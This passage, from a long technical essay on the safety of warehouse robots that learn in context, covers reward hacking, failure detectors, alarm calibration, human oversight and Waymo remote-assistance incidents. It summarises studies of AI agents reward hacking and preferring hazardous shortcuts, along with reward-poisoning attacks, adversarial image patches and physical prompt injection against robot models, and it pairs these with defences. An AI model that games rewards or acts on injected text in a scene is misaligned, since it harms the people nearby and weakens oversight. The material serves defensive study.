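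This is closer to the warehouse case, because the robot only has to learn from a log that is wrong and doesn't need to find a hidden file. Chen's group found that adding examples with wrong feedback to the training can help. Ordinary training had raised the number of hacking errors by Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 229 to 855. With the added examples, the number fell to 85, although the model became slightly worse on a separate set of problems.

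A robot maker could similarly delete some costs at random during training, so that the policy relies less on any single cost of zero. This would probably help less than it did with programs, because a model can compare a wrong test with the problem statement, but nothing in the robot's record contradicts a cost of zero for the glass.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested a situation much like the shortcut past the glass. Language models moved through a small grid where the shortest path crossed a hazard that the instructions did not mention. The models preferred that path whether or not a supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the reward it could observe but 13.39 on a hidden score that included safety. Training smaller models on the observed reward widened the gap, because they settled on a rewarding route before they had found the safe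 one.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends judging any improvement by evidence independent of the score that produced it. For the warehouse robot, this means inspecting the glass itself in addition to reading the log.

### Why the critics and a quiet log give little warning

The robot's cost critics are not independent evidence, because they learned from recorded costs. Suppose the true harm at step $i$ is $c_i + u_i$, where $c_i$ is the recorded cost and $u_i$ the harm that nobody recorded. With enough training data, a critic's estimate approaches

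$$Q^c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i \ge t} c_i \,\middle|\, s_t = s,\, a_t = a\right].$$

The unrecorded harm $u_i$ does not appear in it. If every recorded trip past a glass panel had a cost of zero, the correct prediction for the next trip is zero, even if the panel is about to fall out. More data of the same kind only reduces the critic's uncertainty about that prediction. Shinde and colleagues' explorer is similarly limited to predicting a kind of danger that the robot can measure.

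Disagreement among critics can also show that they had little training data for a situation. If four critics predict costs of 0, 0, 1 and 3 for a reach past an unfamiliar object, someone should look at that object. Q-Barrier acts cautiously in such cases but doesn't alert anyone, so the maker should also log the spread of the critics' predictions. This is especially important in the first runs, because all four critics may well predict zero once the context contains dozens of trips with no cost. Disagreement can therefore point to a new object with no cost term or sensor, but it is unlikely to reveal wear, delayed harm or events in the next aisle.

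A log without costs is weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose the software registers only a share $q$ of harmful events. After $n$ independent clean runs, the 95% confidence limit on the rate of harmful runs then rises from about $3/n$ to

$$p \approx \frac{3}{nq},$$

if each harmful run contains one such event. For 300 quiet runs, the limit is 10% instead of 1% if the software registers one event in ten. If it registers none, the log sets no limit at all.

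Testers can estimate $q$ by staging the event, but only for hazards they have thought of. If they steer a box against a dummy panel 20 times and the log records two contacts, the estimate is 10%, though $q$ could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%.

Falling costs are just as ambiguous, because the curve would look the same whether the robot had learned to avoid the racks or had started touching the glass instead.

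### Novelty and failure detectors

Some detectors don't need a cost signal. FIPER, which Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) present in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raises an alarm when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its policy is also uncertain what to do. To measure novelty, it compares two networks:

$$s(O) = \lVert f_\theta(O) - g(O) \rVert_2 .$$

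The network $g$ has fixed random weights, and $f_\theta$ learns to reproduce its output on observations $O$ from successful runs. The two outputs nearly match on similar observations but diverge on unfamiliar ones, which raises the score.

To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples possible movement sequences from the policy and estimates their entropy, which is low if they cluster around a few clear options and high if they scatter. It adds up each score over a short time window and raises an alarm only if both totals are too high. Römer's group found that FIPER predicted failures earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods across five simulated and real environments.

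Requiring both conditions keeps FIPER from raising an alarm at every new box, but it could make FIPER miss a learned shortcut. When the robot first approaches the glass, the panel may be unfamiliar and the policy uncertain. By the third run, the policy has succeeded there before and will probably be more certain, so the alarm would not sound even if the novelty score remained high. The operator should therefore log the novelty score separately and inspect the places where it was high.

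FIPER also predicts whether the robot will fail at its task, not whether it will do harm. The same is true of *FailureSpot* (2026), whose developers marked a failure when a robot first clearly departed from its task, for example by missing the object or getting stuck. A robot that brushes the glass but still delivers the box has not failed by this definition. *SAFECAST* (2026) aims to keep failure detectors reliable when conditions differ from those in training, which matters in an unfamiliar aisle but doesn't change what counts as failure. These detectors can catch unrecorded harm only when it disrupts the task, for example when worn tyres make the robot skid or a box slips from the gripper.

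### Setting the alarm threshold

FIPER and FailureSpot set their thresholds by conformal prediction, a way to choose a threshold with a known rate of false alarms. In its simplest form, engineers collect $M$ successful runs, note the highest score in each and sort these scores from low to high. For a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position

$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

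With 99 runs and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th score. FIPER and FailureSpot use thresholds that vary during a run because the scores do too. A 5% rate would give the warehouse operator about five false alarms in an eight-hour shift.

We cannot tell from this how many failures the detector misses. Zhou and colleagues make this point about SAFE, a similar detector. They also warn that engineers must recalibrate after changing the policy or its encoder, and that raising the threshold just to reduce interventions can hide a decline in safety.

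Calibration is harder for a robot that learns in context. The guarantee requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, but a robot's tenth run differs from its first because it has nine earlier runs in its context. The maker should therefore set separate thresholds for first runs and later runs. A false-alarm rate of 5% requires at least 19 calibration runs in each group.

The calibration runs also have to be harmless, not just successful. If the robot brushed the glass in half of them and still delivered its boxes, the detector will score brushing the glass as normal. Someone has to inspect the aisle after each calibration run before the engineers use the scores from that run.

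### Inspections and near-miss reports

A hazard analysis before the first run can find a missing cost term or sensor. Someone walks down the aisle and, for each object within the robot's reach, asks how the robot could damage it and what the log would record. But nobody could know at that stage that the robot would start to cut the corner, so the analysis needs repeating once the robot has formed habits. A good time to repeat it is when the robot suddenly fetches more boxes with no rise in cost, or when it begins to use one route for most trips.

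On the second visit, the inspector can compare the glass, the racks and the robot's tyres with photographs from before the first run. This can reveal wear, damage below the sensor's threshold, and any delayed harm that has happened by then. The inspector has to open some of the cartons to find cracked jars.

Video from a fixed camera also helps, especially when the hazardous behaviour is a habit. If the robot cuts the corner on 90% of its trips, a reviewer who watches two randomly chosen trips has a 99% chance of seeing it happen at least once. If it does so on only 2% of trips, the reviewer would have to watch 149 randomly chosen trips for a 95% chance. The reviewer still has to recognise the contact as a problem.

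People nearby may notice harm that the sensors and cameras do not cover. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a box that slides to the edge of a shelf and stops. Zhou and colleagues include near misses among the events that a safety evaluation should report. At the warehouse, a report needs only the time, the place and a sentence about what happened. The operator then finds that moment in the robot's log. If the log shows no cost, the hazard list needs a new entry.

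Reports are especially useful for detecting harm in the next aisle and boxes that shift after the robot has left. They are less useful in the robot's own aisle, because the rule that keeps people out means nobody is there to see any harm. A month without reports may mean that nothing happened, that nobody saw what happened, or that nobody thought it worth writing down.

Changing the workspace is sometimes a better response to a hazard than changing the cost rule. A contact threshold of 10 newtons would catch the brush against the glass, but it would also count the swing of every heavy box as a contact, and these false contacts would soon use up a budget of 2. It is simpler to put a padded rail in front of the panel, far enough away that a box cannot reach the glass. The operator also has to clear the context, because it still contains all the trips past the glass with a cost of zero.

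## Protecting the robot's context from tampering

The brush against the glass entered the context as harmless because nobody had planned for it. Someone could also deliberately corrupt the rewards, costs or observations that enter the context, which is called context poisoning. For example, a shift manager who wants more deliveries might muffle a contact sensor, or an intruder on the warehouse network might change the logged numbers.

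Researchers have long studied tampering with rewards, but mostly as an attack on training. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) gives the example of an untrusted simulator in which an attacker changes the rewards so that the agent learns the attacker's preferred policy instead of the best one. An ordinary policy stops using rewards once its weights are frozen, so false rewards no longer affect it, but a policy that learns in context keeps using rewards after release. An attacker can therefore change the robot's behaviour after it has passed all its tests, without access to the maker's laboratory at any stage.

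### Poisoned rewards

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) studied this kind of attack on a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT). A DPT learns by imitation, as in algorithm distillation, but it copies the best action for each situation rather than the steps of a learning algorithm. Each training example pairs a record of earlier steps with the correct action for a new state.

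In their model, the attacker alters a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rewards. At step $h$ the environment produces the true reward $\bar r_h$, and the agent receives

$$\tilde r_h = \begin{cases} r_h^{\dagger} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon,\\ \bar r_h & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $r_h^{\dagger}$ is the attacker's number. The attacker knows the true reward, but the agent doesn't know which rewards are false. The attacker tries to make the agent's true total reward as low as possible without changing the rewards too much:

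$$\max_{\phi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\bar r_h\Big] - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\ \lVert \mu_\phi - \mu_R\rVert_2 - B\big).$$

Here $\phi$ describes the attack, $\mu_R$ lists the true average rewards, and $\mu_\phi$ lists the average altered rewards. $B$ is the attack budget, which is separate from the safety budget, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for exceeding $B$. A similar penalty limits the spread of the altered rewards.

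Suppose the best of five slot machines pays 0.9 on average and the worst pays 0.1. The attacker alters 40% of the rewards, subtracting 2 from those of the best machine and adding 2 to those of the worst. The average observed rewards are then $0.9 - 0.4 \times 2 = 0.1$ and $0.1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 0.9$, so the two machines' averages are swapped. The attack fits within the budget of 3 that Sasnauskas's group used, because its size is $\sqrt{2^2+2^2} \approx 2.8$. A careful learner could still identify the best machine, since most of its rewards remain near 0.9 while the false ones lie near −1.1.

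### Training against a population of attackers

The group's defence, AT-DPT, teaches the network to recover in this way. The training program draws 200 tasks and gives each its own attacker. In every round, the network acts on poisoned rewards, and each attacker then updates its attack to lower the true reward further. The network then trains to predict the correct action from the poisoned record, using answers from an oracle that knows the best action in each task.

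The table shows regret over 500 choices between five slot machines, with 40% of the rewards altered. Regret is the true reward lost by not always choosing the best machine, and choosing at random would give a regret of about 167. Robust Thompson sampling and crUCB are standard algorithms modified to withstand corrupted rewards. In the last column, each method faces attackers trained against it. The attackers used against AT-DPT came from a separate training run.

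| Method | No attack | Random offsets | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 33.9 | 92.5 |
| crUCB | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |

AT-DPT was clearly the best against trained attackers, but these attackers used the same offsets throughout. Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained adaptive attackers, which could change tactics in response to the agent's choices. Against these, AT-DPT's regret rose to 88.1, not reliably better than an ordinary DPT's 97.9. Training against adaptive attackers reduced it to 37.1, but raised regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3 and regret against fixed attackers from 22.8 to 38.0. The researchers describe this last increase as quite small, although it is about two thirds. A robot maker therefore has to decide which attackers to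 prepare for.

The method also worked in two larger tasks, where the attacker again altered 40% of the rewards. The first was a five-by-five grid with one goal worth 1 per step and another worth 2, and the attacker could change each reward by at most 1. Under an attacker trained against it, an ordinary DPT's total reward fell from 306.8 to 143.5, while AT-DPT earned 242.2 under its own attacker. But without an attack, AT-DPT earned 267.4, about 13% less than the ordinary DPT. In the second task, a three-dimensional world seen through small camera images, AT-DPT earned 104.8 under its own attacker and the ordinary DPT 70.2. When the attacker altered only 10% of the rewards in that world, PPO, a standard algorithm that updates its weights, did about as well as AT-DPT.

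In one attack in the grid, the attacker added 1 to the better goal's reward of 2. The network had never received a reward of 3 in training, and it settled in a place with a low reward instead. After another round of training, it ignored the false 3.

For a warehouse robot, the need for an oracle is probably the biggest obstacle. A simulator contains the crossbar's position and can often compute a good reach, but not always the best one. When Sasnauskas's group replaced 30% of the oracle's answers with the second-best machine, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2. The group ran its experiments in simulation and tampered only with rewards, not with costs or observations.

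### Random noise and deliberate attacks

Adding random errors to the rewards in training may not prepare a policy for tampering, because independent errors with an average of zero largely cancel out. If each reward has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 rewards is typically off by about 0.1. An attacker who subtracts 2 from 40% of the rewards lowers the average by 0.8, however many rewards the robot collects.

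Attackers also choose where to put their errors, while the random offsets in the table are untargeted. The offsets still don't cancel out, because the test program draws one for each machine and keeps it. For Thompson sampling, the random offsets raised regret from 8.7 to 34.2, and the trained attacker raised it to 94.3.

The direction of a tampering change matters even more with camera images. Suppose a robot's estimate of danger is a weighted sum of the $d$ numbers in an image. A small change in the most harmful direction then shifts the estimate about $\sqrt{d}$ times as much as a typical random change of the same size. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 150,528 numbers, so the factor is about 390. Real networks are more complicated, but a small change affects them in roughly this way.

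Training on random offsets helps a little against a deliberate attacker. When the attacker targeted the ordinary DPT, regret was about 60 for the ordinary DPT, 40 for a network trained on random offsets and 24 for AT-DPT. Against random offsets, AT-DPT did no better than the ordinary DPT. The maker therefore has to test faults and attacks separately, and the attack tests need someone who tries to defeat the specific policy being tested.

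### False costs

Nobody seems to have tested tampered costs in in-context reinforcement learning, so their effects have to be inferred from how these policies use costs. In SCARED, the method of Moeini and colleagues, each recorded cost reduces the remaining budget. If an attacker hides each contact with probability $q$, a policy that uses its whole apparent budget $\delta$ will have a true expected cost of

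$$\frac{\delta}{1-q}.$$

With a budget of 2, the robot can make an expected 4 contacts per run if half are hidden, and 20 if nine in ten are hidden. In simulation, SCARED often used much less than its budget, which would give some protection at first. But as with the glass panel, the robot may learn to repeat the hidden contact, and the false record stays in the context when the budget resets.

A-Lag, Kwon and colleagues' runtime correction, would fail similarly. In the earlier example, a run with a cost of 9 and a budget of 4 raised the multiplier from 0 to 5. If an attacker reduced the recorded cost to 3, the multiplier would stay at 0 and the next run would have no penalty.

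An attacker can stop the robot by reporting costs that are too high. With a budget of 2, two false contacts make the cost counter halt the run. The owner loses deliveries, and repeated stops may tempt the operator to raise the budget or switch the counter off. An attacker can also cause real damage by placing false costs selectively. If the log records every safe approach from the left as a contact, the policy may go back to reaching straight at the crossbar.

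The closest work, *TCRL* (2026), trains a cost critic to estimate the highest total cost an attacker could cause by altering what the agent observes, and requires this worst case to stay within the safety limit. The guarantee covers only alterations up to a size chosen in advance. It also assumes the costs themselves are correct, so it would not help against a muffled contact sensor.

### Attacks on cameras, messages and instructions

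An attacker who cannot access the log may still control what the robot perceives. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, placed a ball with a specially designed surface in view of two robot foundation models, π0 and RDT. Average success rates fell by between 31.2% and 39.9%, and to nearly zero in complex scenes. The tests included real robots. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, produced disruptive image patches without knowing the target model's architecture, so keeping a model's design secret is weak protection.

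An attacker can also use written words, because many of these models treat text in a scene as an instruction. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates above 80% in real-world tests across the models tested, and the attacks also worked in poor light and with blurred images. The warehouse robot passes hundreds of printed labels, so its maker should keep text from the camera out of the channel that carries the operator's instructions.

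False camera, laser, motion, position or touch signals can also make a robot perceive objects that aren't there or miss real hazards, according to *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robot security, describes a laser attack that hid objects from a self-driving system. It also describes an attack on messages between a robot vacuum cleaner and its remote language model, in which the attacker could delete information about obstacles or replace a safe command with an unsafe one.

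A table of recent attacks in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists several tests on real robots, including one of instructions on a piece of paper, but others took place only in simulation. These studies mostly measure how a robot behaves during the attack. A robot that learns in context might keep behaving badly after someone has removed the ball or the paper, because the misleading attempts would still be in its record, but this seems to be untested.

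### Checking what enters the context

The first defence is a separate, authenticated channel for costs. A small computer reads the contact sensors, computes the cost and attaches a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The policy's computer rejects any cost without a valid code. Messages also need serial numbers, so that nobody can replay an old message reporting zero cost, and the robot has to stop if a number is missing.

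Authentication proves where a number came from but not that it is true. For example, a muffled sensor sends a false zero with a valid authentication code. Keys can also leak. Gong and colleagues describe a corrupted software package that stole robots' security credentials and let the attacker send false messages that passed authentication.

Plausibility checks can catch some false readings from genuine sensors. A hard contact should appear in the wrist's force reading, the motor current and the movement of the arm. If the arm stops abruptly but the wrist sensor reads zero, the robot should halt until someone has checked it. An attacker then has to falsify several signals consistently, which is harder but still possible. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) presents a joint attack on a model's images, its instructions and the match between them. Light contacts may not disturb the other signals enough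 to reveal a false zero.

Xu's group proposes training the vision network to produce similar internal representations for clean and attacked images. This could reduce the effect of patches like those used in training, but a new kind of attack may still work.

The software can also limit how much one run changes the robot's behaviour. The simplest way is to reject impossible values, such as the reward of 3 in the grid. A stricter rule, like the one in crUCB, removes the highest and lowest values before averaging. If nine runs on one route have rewards near 8 and a false tenth has 80, the plain average is 15.2, but without the highest and lowest values it is 8. This helps little when 40% of the rewards are false, as the table shows.

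Applying the same rule to costs would be dangerous, because a run with 20 real contacts is also an outlier, and removing it would hide the event that matters most. The robot should treat a high cost as real until a person has checked it.

Limiting how much the policy's action probabilities can change would avoid this problem if the limit applied only to increases in the probability of risky actions. If a fast reach starts at a probability of 10%, which can at most double after each run, it needs at least four runs to rise to 90%. One false success therefore cannot make the robot choose the fast reach almost every time, and the robot can still abandon it immediately. The limit would also slow learning from genuine rewards, and an attacker could get around it by spreading the false rewards over many runs.

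### Protecting stored records

A saved context needs more protection than one that never leaves the robot. Operators may want to reuse a good record, as Shi's group did in simulation, and someone could alter the file in between. To prevent this, the software can compute a fingerprint after every run from the previous fingerprint and the new episode:

$$f_k = \mathrm{Hash}(f_{k-1}, \tau_k).$$

The robot then signs the last fingerprint together with its own identity, the aisle and an expiry time. If anyone changes, removes or reorders an episode, the fingerprints no longer match and the robot refuses the file. This uses standard cryptography, but nobody seems to have tested it on a robot that learns in context.

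A signature doesn't make the original record true. If the robot learned from a false zero, it will sign that record too. Expiry limits how long such a record stays in use, but at twelve runs an hour, even an eight-hour limit allows 96 runs. If robots share records, one poisoned record could mislead the whole fleet.

Signed records also help investigators. Gong and colleagues note that many robots lack complete records of where their data and model updates came from, which makes it hard to tell which component failed. After suspected tampering, the operator should save a copy of the context before clearing it. Clearing removes poisoned experience but not a backdoor, which is a hidden response that an attacker has trained into the weights and that a trigger sets off. The security survey lists a backdoor designed to survive later fine-tuning.

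### Limits that do not depend on the context

Every defence so far can fail and let the robot learn something dangerous. This is another reason to keep the force and speed limits in a separate controller, where a false history cannot raise them. The budget filter and the cost counter lack this protection because both use recorded costs.

The robot can still break goods while moving within these limits, and an attacker can target the sensors the limits depend on. A separation monitor that relies on a laser scanner may fail to stop the robot if a false signal hides a person. The switch on the aisle gate and the limit on arm force should therefore work without the scanner, and their settings should not be changeable over the network that carries the policy's data.

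## Organising human oversight

Force limits and a locked gate work even when nobody is watching, but neither can detect a cracked jar or a muffled contact sensor. People have to find harm that produces no cost signal, judge whether strange readings come from tampering or a loose cable, decide whether to change the safety budget, and end a deployment that has gone wrong. These tasks require knowledge of the site, and people usually have minutes or hours to decide. Automatic protection has to handle hazards that develop within a second or two, because a person cannot respond in time.

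### How far the robot travels before a person can stop it

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving at 1.5 metres per second. A supervisor who notices a hazard on a screen takes about a second to react, and the video link and the stop command add perhaps half a second of delay. Before it starts to brake, the robot travels

$$1.5 \times (1 + 0.5) = 2.25 \text{ metres}.$$

Braking takes another 0.75 metres and one more second. In those 2.5 seconds, a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers 4 metres. Even with the right screen in view and a hand on the button, the supervisor would have to notice the danger when the person and the robot are 7 metres apart. The automatic separation monitor needs only about 3 metres.

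Half a second is a realistic delay for a remote stop, which needs the picture to travel one way and the command the other. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, draws on answers from seven US companies about the remote staff who help their driverless vehicles. The average one-way delays they disclosed ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and one company gave a worst case of 500. At Motional, the picture took 300 milliseconds and the command 80. Waymo's overseas staff had a one-way delay of 250 milliseconds, which comes to half a second if it is the same in both directions.

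Most of these companies let remote staff advise a vehicle but not drive it. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some Waymo staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, but Waymo told Congress that this had happened only in training. Tesla's staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. With a half-second delay, a car travels 0.45 metres at 2 miles per hour, and 2.2 metres at 10 miles per hour, before it responds. A warehouse that lets supervisors steer a stuck robot should also set a very low speed limit, and the robot's own controller should enforce it.

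A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows what a remote assistant can usefully do. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but still struck a student, who had minor injuries. An assistant in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. If the car had relied on that assistant to brake, a delay of 1.5 seconds would have let it travel another 11 metres before braking.

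### How many robots one person can help

Suppose ten robots each ask for help twice an hour, and each request takes the supervisor two minutes on average. That makes $a = 20$ requests an hour, and the supervisor can answer $s = 30$. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random, the time per answer also varies randomly, and the supervisor takes requests in order. The share of time the supervisor is busy, $\rho$, and the average wait before help begins, $W$, are then

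$$\rho = \frac{a}{s} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad W = \frac{\rho}{s-a} = \frac{2/3}{10}\ \text{hours} = 4\ \text{minutes}.$$

About one request in eight waits more than ten minutes, even though the supervisor is free for twenty minutes of the hour. The table shows how quickly the wait grows with more robots.

| Robots | Supervisors | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 33% | 1 minute |
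| 10 | 1 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 12 | 1 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 14 | 1 | 93% | 28 minutes |
| 10 | 2 | 33% | 15 seconds |
| 20 | 2 | 67% | 1.6 minutes |

Two supervisors who share twenty robots do better than two who each look after ten, because one can take the next request while the other is busy.

The model overestimates the wait in one way, because a stopped robot makes no new requests. Allowing for this reduces the average wait for ten robots to about two minutes. But requests are also independent in the model, whereas a power cut or a wet floor can stop every robot at once. If all ten robots request help together and each request takes exactly two minutes to handle, the last robot waits 18 minutes.

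Each robot therefore needs a safe way to wait. It should lower its load, hold it without power if necessary, apply its brakes and stay clear of exits and the aisle gate. The protective functions must stay active, and the policy must not introduce new behaviour while the robot waits.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant (Waymo, 2026). A warehouse can't simply copy this ratio, because an assistant's workload depends on how often help is requested and how long each answer takes. If each of the 43 vehicles sent a request about once every two hours and each answer took two minutes, one assistant would be busy two thirds of the time. Nobody outside the companies knows the real request rate, because all seven companies refused to disclose it to Markey's office.

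### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and their requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, but by the time of the power cut they no longer suited the size of the fleet.

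*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) repeats figures that Waymo disclosed. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, or fewer than two per car. If each stop had needed two minutes of help and the stops had been evenly spread, about five assistants working continuously could have handled them. The number of requests for help is unknown, but their timing seems to have caused more trouble than their total.

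In 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to collect it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to move the car by hand. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Reports about the cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., although Waymo had suspended its service at 5:55. Stopped vehicles can remain a hazard on the road after a service is suspended.

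Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, points out that some robotaxis blocked others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately.

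The warehouse has the same problem when two robots meet in a narrow aisle, or when ten of them stop at the same wet patch. The supervisor's software should group requests with the same cause so that one answer can serve several robots. It should also show which robot has to move first. Workers need a separate line for reporting danger, with someone to answer it even when the help queue is full. Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they ask for help less often, and it told city officials that it has introduced a system for setting priorities.

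### Robots that ask for help

RAX, Huang and colleagues' exploring system, has a tool for sending requests to its operator. An unusual arm posture had once driven the robot's elbow into a camera. When someone later put a banana in front of that camera, RAX asked for the banana to be moved instead of picking it up, because the forearm would have passed within about 1 cm of the camera. In another task, it asked the operator to tape down a board that had shifted. RAX also learned from its operator. After the robot overloaded a wrist by lifting a bucket while squatting, the operator told it to stand up first, and RAX kept this as a rule.

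RAX relies on a language model that can describe a problem. An ordinary in-context policy only produces movements, so its maker has to decide when the robot should ask for help. Reasonable triggers include a low remaining budget, disagreement among the cost critics and an alarm from a failure detector. KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues presented in 2023, uses the number of plausible next steps. A language model scores several options, and the robot keeps those that pass a threshold set by conformal prediction. The robot acts if exactly one option remains and otherwise asks for help. For example, if reaching from the left scores 0.6, reaching from the right 0.3 and waiting 0.1, a threshold of 0.25 leaves two options, so the robot asks.

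Lowering the threshold makes such a robot ask more often, which lengthens the wait for a response. If each of the ten warehouse robots asks 2.5 times an hour instead of twice, the average wait in the simple model rises from 4 to 10 minutes. At three requests an hour per robot, the supervisor can no longer keep up. A more cautious setting for every robot could therefore leave a robot in real trouble waiting longer.

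KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the person chooses correctly. A wrong answer can undo a machine's correct decision, as happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. The car then asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and no crash occurred. The account doesn't explain why the assistant got it wrong.

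All the companies had assured Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the office cites this case as a reason to doubt them. The warehouse's software should treat a supervisor's answer as evidence about the task, never as permission to relax a hard limit. If the supervisor replies that the aisle is empty but the scanner detects someone, the robot must stay where it is.

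The question should come with a live picture and offer "I can't tell" as an answer, and the robot should stay stopped if the person chooses it. When the answer contradicts strong evidence from the robot's sensors, a second person should check. If each person is wrong in one case out of 50 and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in one case out of 2,500. Two people who look at the same blurred picture will both be wrong more often than that, because their mistakes are not independent.

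### Attention and false alarms

People are poor at watching robots continuously for harm that the cost signal misses. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and report the rare double steps. In a two-hour session, they missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and about a quarter after that. A supervisor with ten video feeds has a harder task, because the volunteers had only one pointer to watch and knew exactly what to look for. The supervisor may not recognise the harm even while looking straight at it.

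Short, active checks, such as aisle inspections and video reviews, suit people better. The owner can measure how well these checks work by staging events, such as leaving a box in front of a fire exit. If the supervisor finds 15 of 20 staged events, about a quarter of similar real events may go unnoticed.

Alarms can direct a supervisor's attention, but only if most of them warrant it. In a study published in 2014, Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded patient monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days and counted an average of 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of more than 12,000 heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. Staff who hear so many false alarms may begin to respond slowly or switch alarms off, which hospitals call alarm fatigue.

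Ten warehouse robots complete 960 runs in an eight-hour shift. Suppose one run in 200 causes harm, and a failure detector catches 80% of those runs and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. The supervisor receives about 52 alarms per shift, of which only four are genuine. If each alarm takes two minutes to check and joins the same queue as help requests, the average wait rises from 4 minutes to about 15. Only alarms that need immediate action should therefore interrupt the supervisor, while the rest can go on a list for the next inspection.

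### Alarms on the budget

An alarm based on how much budget each run has used would soon become a nuisance. Suppose the robot averaged half a contact per run in its supervised trial, contacts happen at random, and each uses 1 unit of a 2-unit budget. An alarm at half the budget would sound in about 39% of runs, or 47 times an hour with ten robots. The cost counter already halts a run that has used up its budget, so a display of the remaining budget is enough here.

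The supervisor needs an alarm on the total damage for the shift. At €4 per contact, the owner who accepts €200 of damage has a budget of 50 units, and an alarm at 40 leaves time to respond. A robot that makes six contacts an hour and drops nothing reaches 40 after six hours and 40 minutes. If the alarm sounds in the third hour, the robot is causing damage much faster than in the trial.

A second alarm, on the rate of spending, would catch this sooner. At an average of six contacts an hour, 13 or more would occur by chance in about one hour in 110. With ten robots, an alarm set at 13 contacts an hour would average less than one false alarm per shift. This calculation assumes that contacts are independent, so the owner should check it against the trial data.

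An unusually quiet hour is also worth checking. At the same average, the probability of an hour with no contacts is about 0.25%. The robot may have learned the aisle well, but a disconnected or muffled sensor would produce the same log. The supervisor can stop the robot and tap the gripper to see whether the software records a contact. If it doesn't, someone has to find out whether the cause is a fault or tampering before the robot starts again.

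### Who may raise the budget

Anyone supervising the robot should be able to lower its budget or stop it without asking permission. Raising the budget means accepting more damage, so that decision should belong to a named person who answers for safety at the site and whose pay does not depend on deliveries. The supervisor on duty is a poor choice because a higher budget would shorten their own queue.

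The main reason to increase the budget is evidence that the present one prevents useful work and that the extra harm is acceptable. The responsible person should have a recent inspection in which the log matched the racks, test results at the proposed budget, and an up-to-date hazard list. Repeated stops are not enough on their own, because they may come from false costs, in which case the sensor needs repair. A late truck is not a reason to increase the budget.

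A request to raise a robot's budget should state how many more expected contacts and how much more damage the increase would allow. For example, raising one robot's budget from 2 to 3 allows up to 96 more expected contacts in a shift, or €384 of damage. The increase should take effect between runs, because a sudden jump in the remaining budget could be unlike anything in the policy's training. It should expire at the end of the shift unless someone renews it.

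### What to log

The log needs enough detail to reconstruct a decision by the robot or its supervisor. For the robot, it should include the sensor data, the action carried out, any layer that changed the action, the recorded cost, the remaining budget and the version of the context in use. For the supervisor, it should include the question, the pictures on the screen, the answer, the supervisor's name, and when the request arrived and the answer was sent. The investigators in Austin knew the wording of the car's question, the reply and where the assistant was working. Without that record, it might have looked as if the car had simply failed to recognise a bus.

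The owner should also record requests, waiting times and interventions for every robot, and the contract with the maker should guarantee access to these figures. San Francisco's officials could not see where each Waymo car had stopped or for how long, because the company claimed its detailed reports were confidential.

### When to end a deployment

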